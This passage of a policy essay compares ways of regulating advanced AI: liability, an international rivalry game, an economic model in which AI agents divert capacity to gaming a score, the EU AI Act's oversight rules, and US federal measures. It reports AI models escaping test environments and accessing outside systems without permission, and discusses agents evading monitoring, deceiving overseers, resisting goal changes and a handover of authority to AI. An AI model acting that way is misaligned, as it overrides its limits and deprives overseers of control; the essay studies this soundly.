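These studies are better evidence for faster review than for no review. The user fees paid for faster review, but companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it, whereas an AI system can harm people who never used it. The argument from delay therefore applies most clearly to something like a diagnostic tool that has good trial results and whose worst failures doctors would notice and could correct.

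### Liability after harm

If developers need no permission, something else has to make them careful. Liability for any damage their systems cause fits this approach best. With liability, the regulator does not have to predict which systems are dangerous. The developer, which usually knows the system best, decides how much to spend on safety, and courts judge harms after they happen.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an agent with a 1% chance per year of causing $5 billion of damage. The company would pay an average of $50 million a year, so it makes sense to spend up to that much on removing the danger. That is also the expected cost to everyone else. Now suppose the damage would be $1 trillion. The expected damage rises to $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It has no financial reason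 to spend more than that on removing the danger, which is 1% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit to whatever insurers could pay and give them a reason to inspect the agent, but a trillion-dollar claim would probably ruin them too. After a loss of control, there might also be no working court to sue in.

Victims must also show whose system harmed them. An attacker can run a downloaded model on a private computer and leave no trail to its developer. Agents from several companies may cause damage together, and a slow decline in people's skills can't be traced to a particular date or company. If victims can trace only one harm in ten, the company expects to pay a tenth of the damage. Courts could multiply awards by ten to make up for the untraced harms, but this works only if the company can afford to pay.

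Another difficulty comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's second mark, their objection to burdening toolmakers for what malicious users do. Those users seldom have the money to compensate anyone. Liability works best when an identifiable agent does moderate damage, such as deleting a customer's database, and is least effective against the catastrophes that worry supporters of a ban.

### The argument from rivalry

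A country that insists on control may also lose ground to one that does not. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, Koonin names three obstacles to restraint: other countries' compliance is hard to verify, governments follow their own interests, and voters dislike giving up beneficial applications. The paper recommends strengthening resilience and shaping AI development instead of trying to prevent it.

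A simple game with invented numbers shows the logic. Countries A and B each decide whether to require proof of control. AI is worth 6 to a country that keeps the requirement and 8 to one that drops it. If only one country drops it, that country gains another 3 in markets and influence at the other's expense. Each country that drops it also adds an expected harm of 3 to both, because an escaped system would not stay within one country.

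| | B requires control | B puts benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires control** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A puts benefit first** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by dropping the requirement, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and end up with 2 each, although each would have had 6 if both had kept it. A country that keeps the requirement alone gets nothing, because it gives up benefit and influence and still bears the risk from its rival's systems.

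The outcome depends on the size of the harm. A country that drops the requirement gains 5 in benefit and influence, minus whatever harm its own systems add. If that harm is below 1, both countries are better off without the requirement, and putting benefit first is correct. If it is between 1 and 5, they are in the trap shown in the table. If it is above 5, each country does better to require control even if the other refuses, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely enough has no reason to fear falling behind in this race.

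Supporters of control can reply that a treaty would change the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, any penalty above 2 for breaking the agreement would make compliance worthwhile. But the penalty works only if inspectors can catch violations, and the difficulty of catching them is Koonin's first obstacle. Control may also reduce payoffs by less than the table shows if it makes customers more willing to use AI.

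The influence at stake may also be smaller, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view works against the argument from rivalry. They think rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, and in his slides Narayanan urges governments to promote the spread of AI rather than its invention. If they are right, being first brings little lasting influence. With influence set to zero in the game, a country that drops the requirement gains 2 and loses 3, so each country would choose control out of self-interest. It is hard to argue both that AI spreads too slowly to be dangerous and that a country would lose its influence over the future by pausing briefly.

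### Will profit make AI controllable?

Companies have their own reasons to want obedient AI, since an agent that ignores instructions wastes their money. Some people conclude that the market will supply enough control without new rules. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines how far this holds in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (25 November 2026).

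In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score that the owner does not value, such as passing tests without writing software that works. The owner knows this but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity. Out of a total capacity A, the agent diverts an amount b to the score, choosing b to make this sum as large as possible:

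m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the profit from useful work, f is the score, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, m falls because a common loss becomes more likely, which would destroy part of everyone's output but not reduce the score.

Prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they divert a lot, firms have less useful AI for workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which draws the agents back to useful work. The common risk has the opposite effect. As m falls, profit counts for less relative to the score, and agents divert more. In one numerical example, the same economy can settle with about 3% of capacity diverted or with about 87%, depending on what the agents expect others to do.

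Firms consider how much the common loss would hurt them, but not how much their own AI adds to its probability. In the version of the model with one industry, they therefore build too much AI. In Pinter's example, competition leads them to a capacity of 1, while people would be best off with about 0.86. With two industries, firms can instead build too little, because expanding one industry can make useful work in the other more valuable. A uniform limit on AI would then fail to distinguish between industries with too much AI and those with too little.

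In Pinter's model, owners can also buy verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. They buy some because it is profitable, and for a given amount of AI they do not necessarily buy too little. But the market tends to combine this verification with too much AI, so shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification would make people better off.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, though their guesses are weak evidence about how AI agents behave. The models' central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, and that the chance over a year of an event that destroys at least 5% of output is 0.1% to 1.3%. Pinter reads this as relatively little diversion for now, but a 1.3% chance of such a loss would be a considerable risk to run every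 year. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied implied much higher loss probabilities, of about 68% and 83%.

The model makes two assumptions that favour the market. The first is that agents care about profit to some extent. If they did not, no change in prices would restrain them. The second is that the common loss leaves people with part of their income and an economy that continues, so the model does not cover a permanent loss of control.

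### Handing over decisions

If benefit comes first and an AI system makes some decision demonstrably better than people do, it is hard to justify leaving that decision to people. AI leaders argued about this in public in November 2026. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

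The report also included past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

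Executives at Anthropic's rivals had been speaking up for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

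Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes handing over governance but thinks more independence for AI is clearly desirable in many specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports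 that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Everyone quoted has a commercial stake in the argument, and their stated positions are closer than they appear in the headlines. None of the executives called for AI to govern people, and they differ more over which decisions count as governing. A system that chooses which patient receives a donated kidney performs a task but also exercises power over life and death, which societies usually regulate by law. In a 2024 essay that Axios cites, Amodei imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, which looks much more like government.

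A regulator might do better to ask whether people can reverse a decision. A parliament that lets AI run air traffic control, and can reverse that choice, has kept control at the level that matters most. But its power to reverse the choice weakens if, ten years later, no human controllers still know how to do the job.

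## Control that rises with risk: the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires more control over systems that could do more harm, a middle course between banning powerful AI and releasing it by default. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The main duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or later, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in July 2026, postponed them.

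### The case for proportionality

A human check is worth its cost only if the mistakes it catches would cost more than catching them. Suppose a check costs €1 per decision and catches one error in every thousand decisions, so that catching an error costs €1,000. That is too much for a spam filter, since a misfiled email rarely costs anyone €1,000. It is worth paying for a system that rejects job applicants, because someone wrongly turned down may lose months of pay. A single rule for both systems would either require wasteful checks on the spam filter or leave job applicants unprotected.

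Proportionality can justify a ban if the possible harm is large enough, and no rule at all if it is small, so people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on how to regulate spam filters. But it requires estimating the harm in advance. Regulators have many cases of biased hiring to learn from but no case of a permanent loss of control, so proportionality guides them much better on hiring tools than on the most capable models.

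The recitals that open the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) list the uptake of AI among the law's purposes, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Uniform rules are meant to help companies. Member states may not add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly allows it, so a company that meets the rules once can sell in all 27 countries.

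### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Legislators sorted uses of AI into lists, and nobody calculates the risk for each system. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the four resulting classes.

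| Class | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Emotion recognition at work, apps that "undress" people in photos | A ban |
| High risk | Hiring tools, facial recognition, safety components of medical devices | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
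| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters, video games | Almost nothing |

A system's class depends largely on its intended purpose, which the company selling it declares in its instructions and advertising. This lets companies know in advance which rules they face. The approach suits general agents less well, because working without supervision does not by itself make a system high-risk. A coding agent that writes ordinary business software is not on the high-risk list, but the same agent would be if a company sold it for ranking job applicants.

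The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Cohen and colleagues wanted to forbid building dangerous agents because one could escape from its developer's computers. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would usually apply too late to prevent such an escape.

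Even the bans can be proportionate. In its 2026 report, the European Commission found that the existing prohibitions did not cover AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The bans on manipulation did not apply because such a system does not manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans apps made for this purpose outright, but bans a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company in xAI's position could keep its image generator on the market by improving its safeguards.

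### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a software company sells a system that reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives an employer a ranked shortlist. The Act calls the seller the provider and the employer the deployer. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the human oversight requirements in Article 14 will apply to the system.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the July 2026 amendments, gives the current wording. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. ISO/IEC's specification would accept another machine as the controller, but the Act requires human oversight. An automated checker like the one in Claude Code could therefore help a recruiter oversee such a system, but not take over the recruiter's role.

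Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the employer to take, or do both.

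Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter might need to know that it reads foreign qualifications poorly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 may be a rank among this week's applicants and not an 80% chance of doing the job well.
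- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by restoring a rejected applicant to the shortlist.
- Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the recruiter stops it while it is sending rejection letters, the applications should remain intact.

The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping a task midway can do damage. The second ability is much weaker, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept every score. Experiments also give some reason to doubt that people oversee machines well.

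The power to override also means little if the recruiter sees only the shortlist. If 2,000 people apply and the system selects 50, the recruiter can remove any of the 50 but cannot reinstate applicants they never see. Reading all 2,000 applications at two minutes each would take about 67 hours and make the system almost pointless. Reading a random 100 of the rejected applications would take a little over three hours and might reveal a pattern of unfair rejections, though it would miss most individual mistakes. The Act does not specify which level of review is "commensurate", so the choice falls first to the provider.

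Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which typically recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police looking for a kidnapped child may not have time to find a second expert. But a false match in these areas can also lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the strictest oversight rule may not apply where people most need it.

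Article 14 mostly concerns what the provider must make possible, while Article 26 covers the duties of the employer as deployer. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, explains that deployers must ensure that their overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who would get into trouble for overruling the system lacks the required authority, even if the software has an override button.

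### Who judges the remaining risk

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update its assessment with what it learns after release. It must first remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

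The sentence does not specify who makes the judgment, but the duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first. For hiring systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, without an outside certifier. National authorities can inspect the system later and, under Article 82, can demand further measures if it presents a risk despite complying with the Act.

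The Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. Suppose a provider tests its shortlisting system on 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and it shortlists 430 of the women and 500 of the men. The women's shortlisting rate is 86% of the men's. The system passes if the provider chose a minimum of 80%, and fails if it chose 90%. The Act does not specify the minimum. A pass would not protect anyone from a discrimination claim, because existing equality law still applies.

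Setting the threshold beforehand stops the provider from adjusting it to fit the result, but the conflict of interest remains, because the provider earns money from each sale and applicants bear most of the harm. Technical standards could narrow the provider's discretion, but the European standards bodies have been late producing them.

Article 9 also leaves open whether "acceptable" takes benefit into account. Suppose an AI system misses 2% of tumours and doctors working without it miss 5%. The system's risk is clearly acceptable if benefit counts, but not if regulators apply a fixed ceiling of 1%, in which case more patients go undiagnosed. The Act's definition of risk covers only harm, but a provider could reasonably argue that judging whether a risk is acceptable requires knowing what people get in return.

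Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If most employers in an industry bought the same screening system, an applicant it scored unfairly could be rejected by all of them. A single provider may have no reasonable way to prevent this harm, because it comes from many employers choosing the same system.

### The hiring system's other duties

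The provider also cannot add a video interview that infers nervousness from an applicant's face. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply that ban to recruitment. The remaining duties fall on the provider and the employer at different stages.

| Stage | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Use suitable, representative data and look for bias | |
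| Before sale | Ensure accuracy and cybersecurity, build in automatic logs, run a quality management system, write documentation and instructions, assess conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system | |
| Before use | | Assign trained overseers and inform workers' representatives; a public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use |
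| After a decision | Correct faults and, if necessary, withdraw the system | Explain the system's role to an applicant who asks, if the decision significantly affected her |

A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the provider would have to report unlawful discrimination as well as physical harm. Rejected applicants can complain to the national authority. Breaking most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%.

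These duties are much heavier than those on a spam filter but much lighter than a licensing requirement. The provider does not need official permission to sell the system, and a private employer does not need permission to use it.

### Where benefit enters the law

Article 7 lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses and explicitly requires it to consider "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society at large. The Commission may add a use in one of the eight listed areas, such as employment or education, if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. A large benefit may influence the judgement about risk, but it cannot justify a removal that would lower overall protection.

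For its first review of the lists, the Commission used consultations and databases of AI incidents, which record only harm, although the law also mentions benefit. It sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, and almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Some of the employment incidents involved systems that scanned CVs. The Commission left traffic-offence cameras off the high-risk list because their consequences are usually less intrusive, and it recommended monitoring AI companions and debt-collection systems.

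Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of their area of use. To qualify, a system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
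- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A tool that converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt. The example system would not, because it evaluates individual applicants from their personal data. This is profiling, which always counts as high-risk in the listed areas (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*). Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document their reasoning and register the system, so authorities can find questionable claims.

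Article 46 lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk system for a limited time before its conformity assessment is finished. The authority needs exceptional reasons, including public security, the protection of life and health, and the protection of the environment or of key infrastructure. An employer's backlog of job applications would not qualify. The police and civil protection services can sometimes start using a system before they apply for permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements, so Article 46 speeds up access to a benefit without allowing an unsafe design.

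For less urgent benefits, the Act offers regulatory sandboxes. A provider agrees on a plan with an authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage. The provider could use a sandbox to find out how many rejected applications a recruiter should sample, and the authority would get some evidence of the system's benefits.

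Article 60 also allows testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. An employer could run the system on real applicants for up to six months, extendable by another six, with an approved plan and usually the applicants' informed consent. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An employer can meet that condition by reconsidering an application, but a test that could result in a system nobody can stop would not meet it.

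### The most capable models

The hiring system may run on a general-purpose model from another company. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists such a company's basic duties, including writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this risk as covering significant effects on the EU market that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. The developer must notify the Commission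 within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold to decide which systems to pause. In the EU, crossing it triggers four further duties under Article 55. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

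The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. *Article 55* requires developers who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

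The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is wider than Bengio and colleagues' definition because it includes cases where people might regain control quite easily. It gives developers something they can test now, such as whether a model deceives its overseers or resists changes to its goals.

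Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For each of the four risks, a developer defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and explains why the risk would be acceptable below a certain tier. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose a developer decides that risk becomes unacceptable once a model evades monitoring in 5% of attempts, but suspects that its tests detect only half of all evasions. A measured rate of 2.5% would then put the model at the limit, so the developer should stop at a somewhat lower measured rate. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until further safeguards have reduced it, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

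This commits developers to stop, but each sets its own limit. Two companies could accept very different chances of the same catastrophe and both comply, if the Commission's AI Office found their reasons adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. These powers suit a model that people can still recall, not one that has escaped, and the Act does not require developers to get a licence first.

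The rules may also fail to cover some models that a company keeps to itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can cover internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model only to design its successor, which is probably how recursive self-improvement would begin, might argue that neither condition applied.

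### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out the amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to the final regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The amendments moved the start of the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

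The Commission had wanted the rules for listed uses to apply six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the member states instead made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. Companies can now plan for that date, but applicants will not be protected any earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

The European Union relaxed several duties as well:

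- Employers and providers must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can use a simpler quality management system, an option that only the smallest firms had before.
- Providers that claim an exemption under Article 6(3) have less information to register.
- AI in machinery moves to the machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.
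- Member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before.

Other changes strengthen supervision. If the hiring system's provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Office will supervise both. It can inspect the company's premises and order access to the system. More companies will also be allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could make hiring systems fairer but reduce privacy somewhat.

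The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total includes savings from changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity rules, so the AI amendments account for only part of it. The estimate leaves out the benefit of systems that reach people sooner and the harm to applicants who wait longer for protection.

More than a hundred civil society groups called the wider package a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but objected to the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3), warning that it would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption too readily. The legislators kept a shorter form of registration. Some European companies had asked for a two-year pause, longer than the one they got. Strong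 evidence shows that standards were late, and enforcing duties that nobody had explained could have delayed useful systems without making them safer. But the postponement also covers duties that do not depend much on technical standards, such as telling applicants that an AI system is assessing them.

A transitional rule makes the delay matter more. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A significant redesign would bring in all the requirements at once, even if it was meant to make the system easier to oversee. Providers therefore have a reason to release systems early and then avoid significant changes.

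## Voluntary federal review and binding state laws: the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. In 2026 the federal government asked companies that build frontier models to let officials test the models and to arrange their own audits, but the companies could refuse. California and New York have passed binding laws, which the White House wants Congress to override.

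President Trump's administration at first treated AI regulation mainly as a burden. Its order against state AI laws, printed in the Federal Register (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argued that fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. Five months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Developers had begun producing models that find security flaws extremely fast. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public use over safety concerns.

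### The federal measures of 2026

No published federal measure lets an official stop a release.

| Measure | What it asks | Of whom | Who can stop a release | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Access for government testers | Developers that sign | The developer | No fine |
| Executive order, 2 June | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Developers of models with advanced hacking ability, if they agree | The developer | None in the order |
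| Framework, August | Unpublished | Companies that choose to take part | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Accord, 29 September | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies | The company | None announced |
| Executive order, 29 September | Saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Federal agencies | Does not concern releases | Does not concern companies |

The testing agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to testing in 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI made further agreements with developers in May 2026. CAISI is not a regulator, so if it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, but the developer decides what to do.

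The federal tests can still be useful. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its secure computing and its expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. For example, a company can check whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but it may not know at which step people who try to make one usually fail.

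Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

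The 30 days therefore pass before the partners get access, and the public usually waits longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and to its partners on 31 March. If the public release follows three weeks later, on 21 April, the public gets the model about seven weeks after the government.

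Some of that delay has a benefit. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. These organisations could use a model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have it. Toner similarly proposes using the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Patients waiting for a drug gain nothing from the wait itself, so the drug-approval studies probably overstate the harm from this kind of delay.

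Thirty days may be too short for the purpose. Google's security researchers at Project Zero normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The administration's draft order in May allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the White House reportedly withdrew that draft over competition with China. The shorter period makes the benefits of a new model available up to two months sooner but leaves less time for repairs.

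The order is also narrow, because it covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that could help someone engineer a biological virus, or one that tended to evade supervision, would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. Evading supervision and hacking probably overlap, since an agent that escapes its restrictions often has to break into something, but the order includes no assessment of whether people can stop the model.

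### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House discussed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would know the details.

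There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest other governments. But these reasons don't explain why the procedure has to be secret, because the public could know how long a review may last, what a company promises when it joins and whether officials may ask it to delay a release without learning anything about the tests. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September by advocates who praised his support for innovation, asked him to publish the framework.

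Smaller labs have the strongest grounds for complaint. A start-up that was not part of the August discussions may have to commit to a release date before it learns whether its model is covered, while a large company that took part knows what the government expects. A month's wait is also harder on a company with one product and enough money for a year than on Google. And because the government helps choose the trusted partners, it influences which businesses get a new model first. The burden on start-ups was part of the justification for the order against state laws, and a federal process they cannot understand imposes the same kind of burden.

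### The accord of 29 September

By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures to the wording of the agreement that followed. Trump signed the agreement at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft, which had taken part in the August talks, did not sign.

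webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
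2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This resembles the way banks and listed companies check their accounts, and it has some of the same strengths. An engineer who finds a problem can report it to someone other than the manager whose launch it would delay. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that had received those warnings could have acted on them, although the accord does not require a committee to stop anything.

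The accord is much weaker on what the auditors should look for. It sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, whereas signatories of the EU's code of practice must set one for themselves in advance. It also does not call for proof that people can interrupt a model. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's controls worked as intended even if they were designed to do very little.

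The accord also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes. Each company picks its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. Financial auditing had the same conflict of interest until a series of accounting scandals led Congress to create a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no such board, and the reported text does not require anyone to publish an audit.

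Trump defended self-policing by saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Complexity does make the work difficult for outside inspectors, but the accord's third layer depends on them. If they can do this work for a company, they could also do it for a government.

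The document says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories read it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

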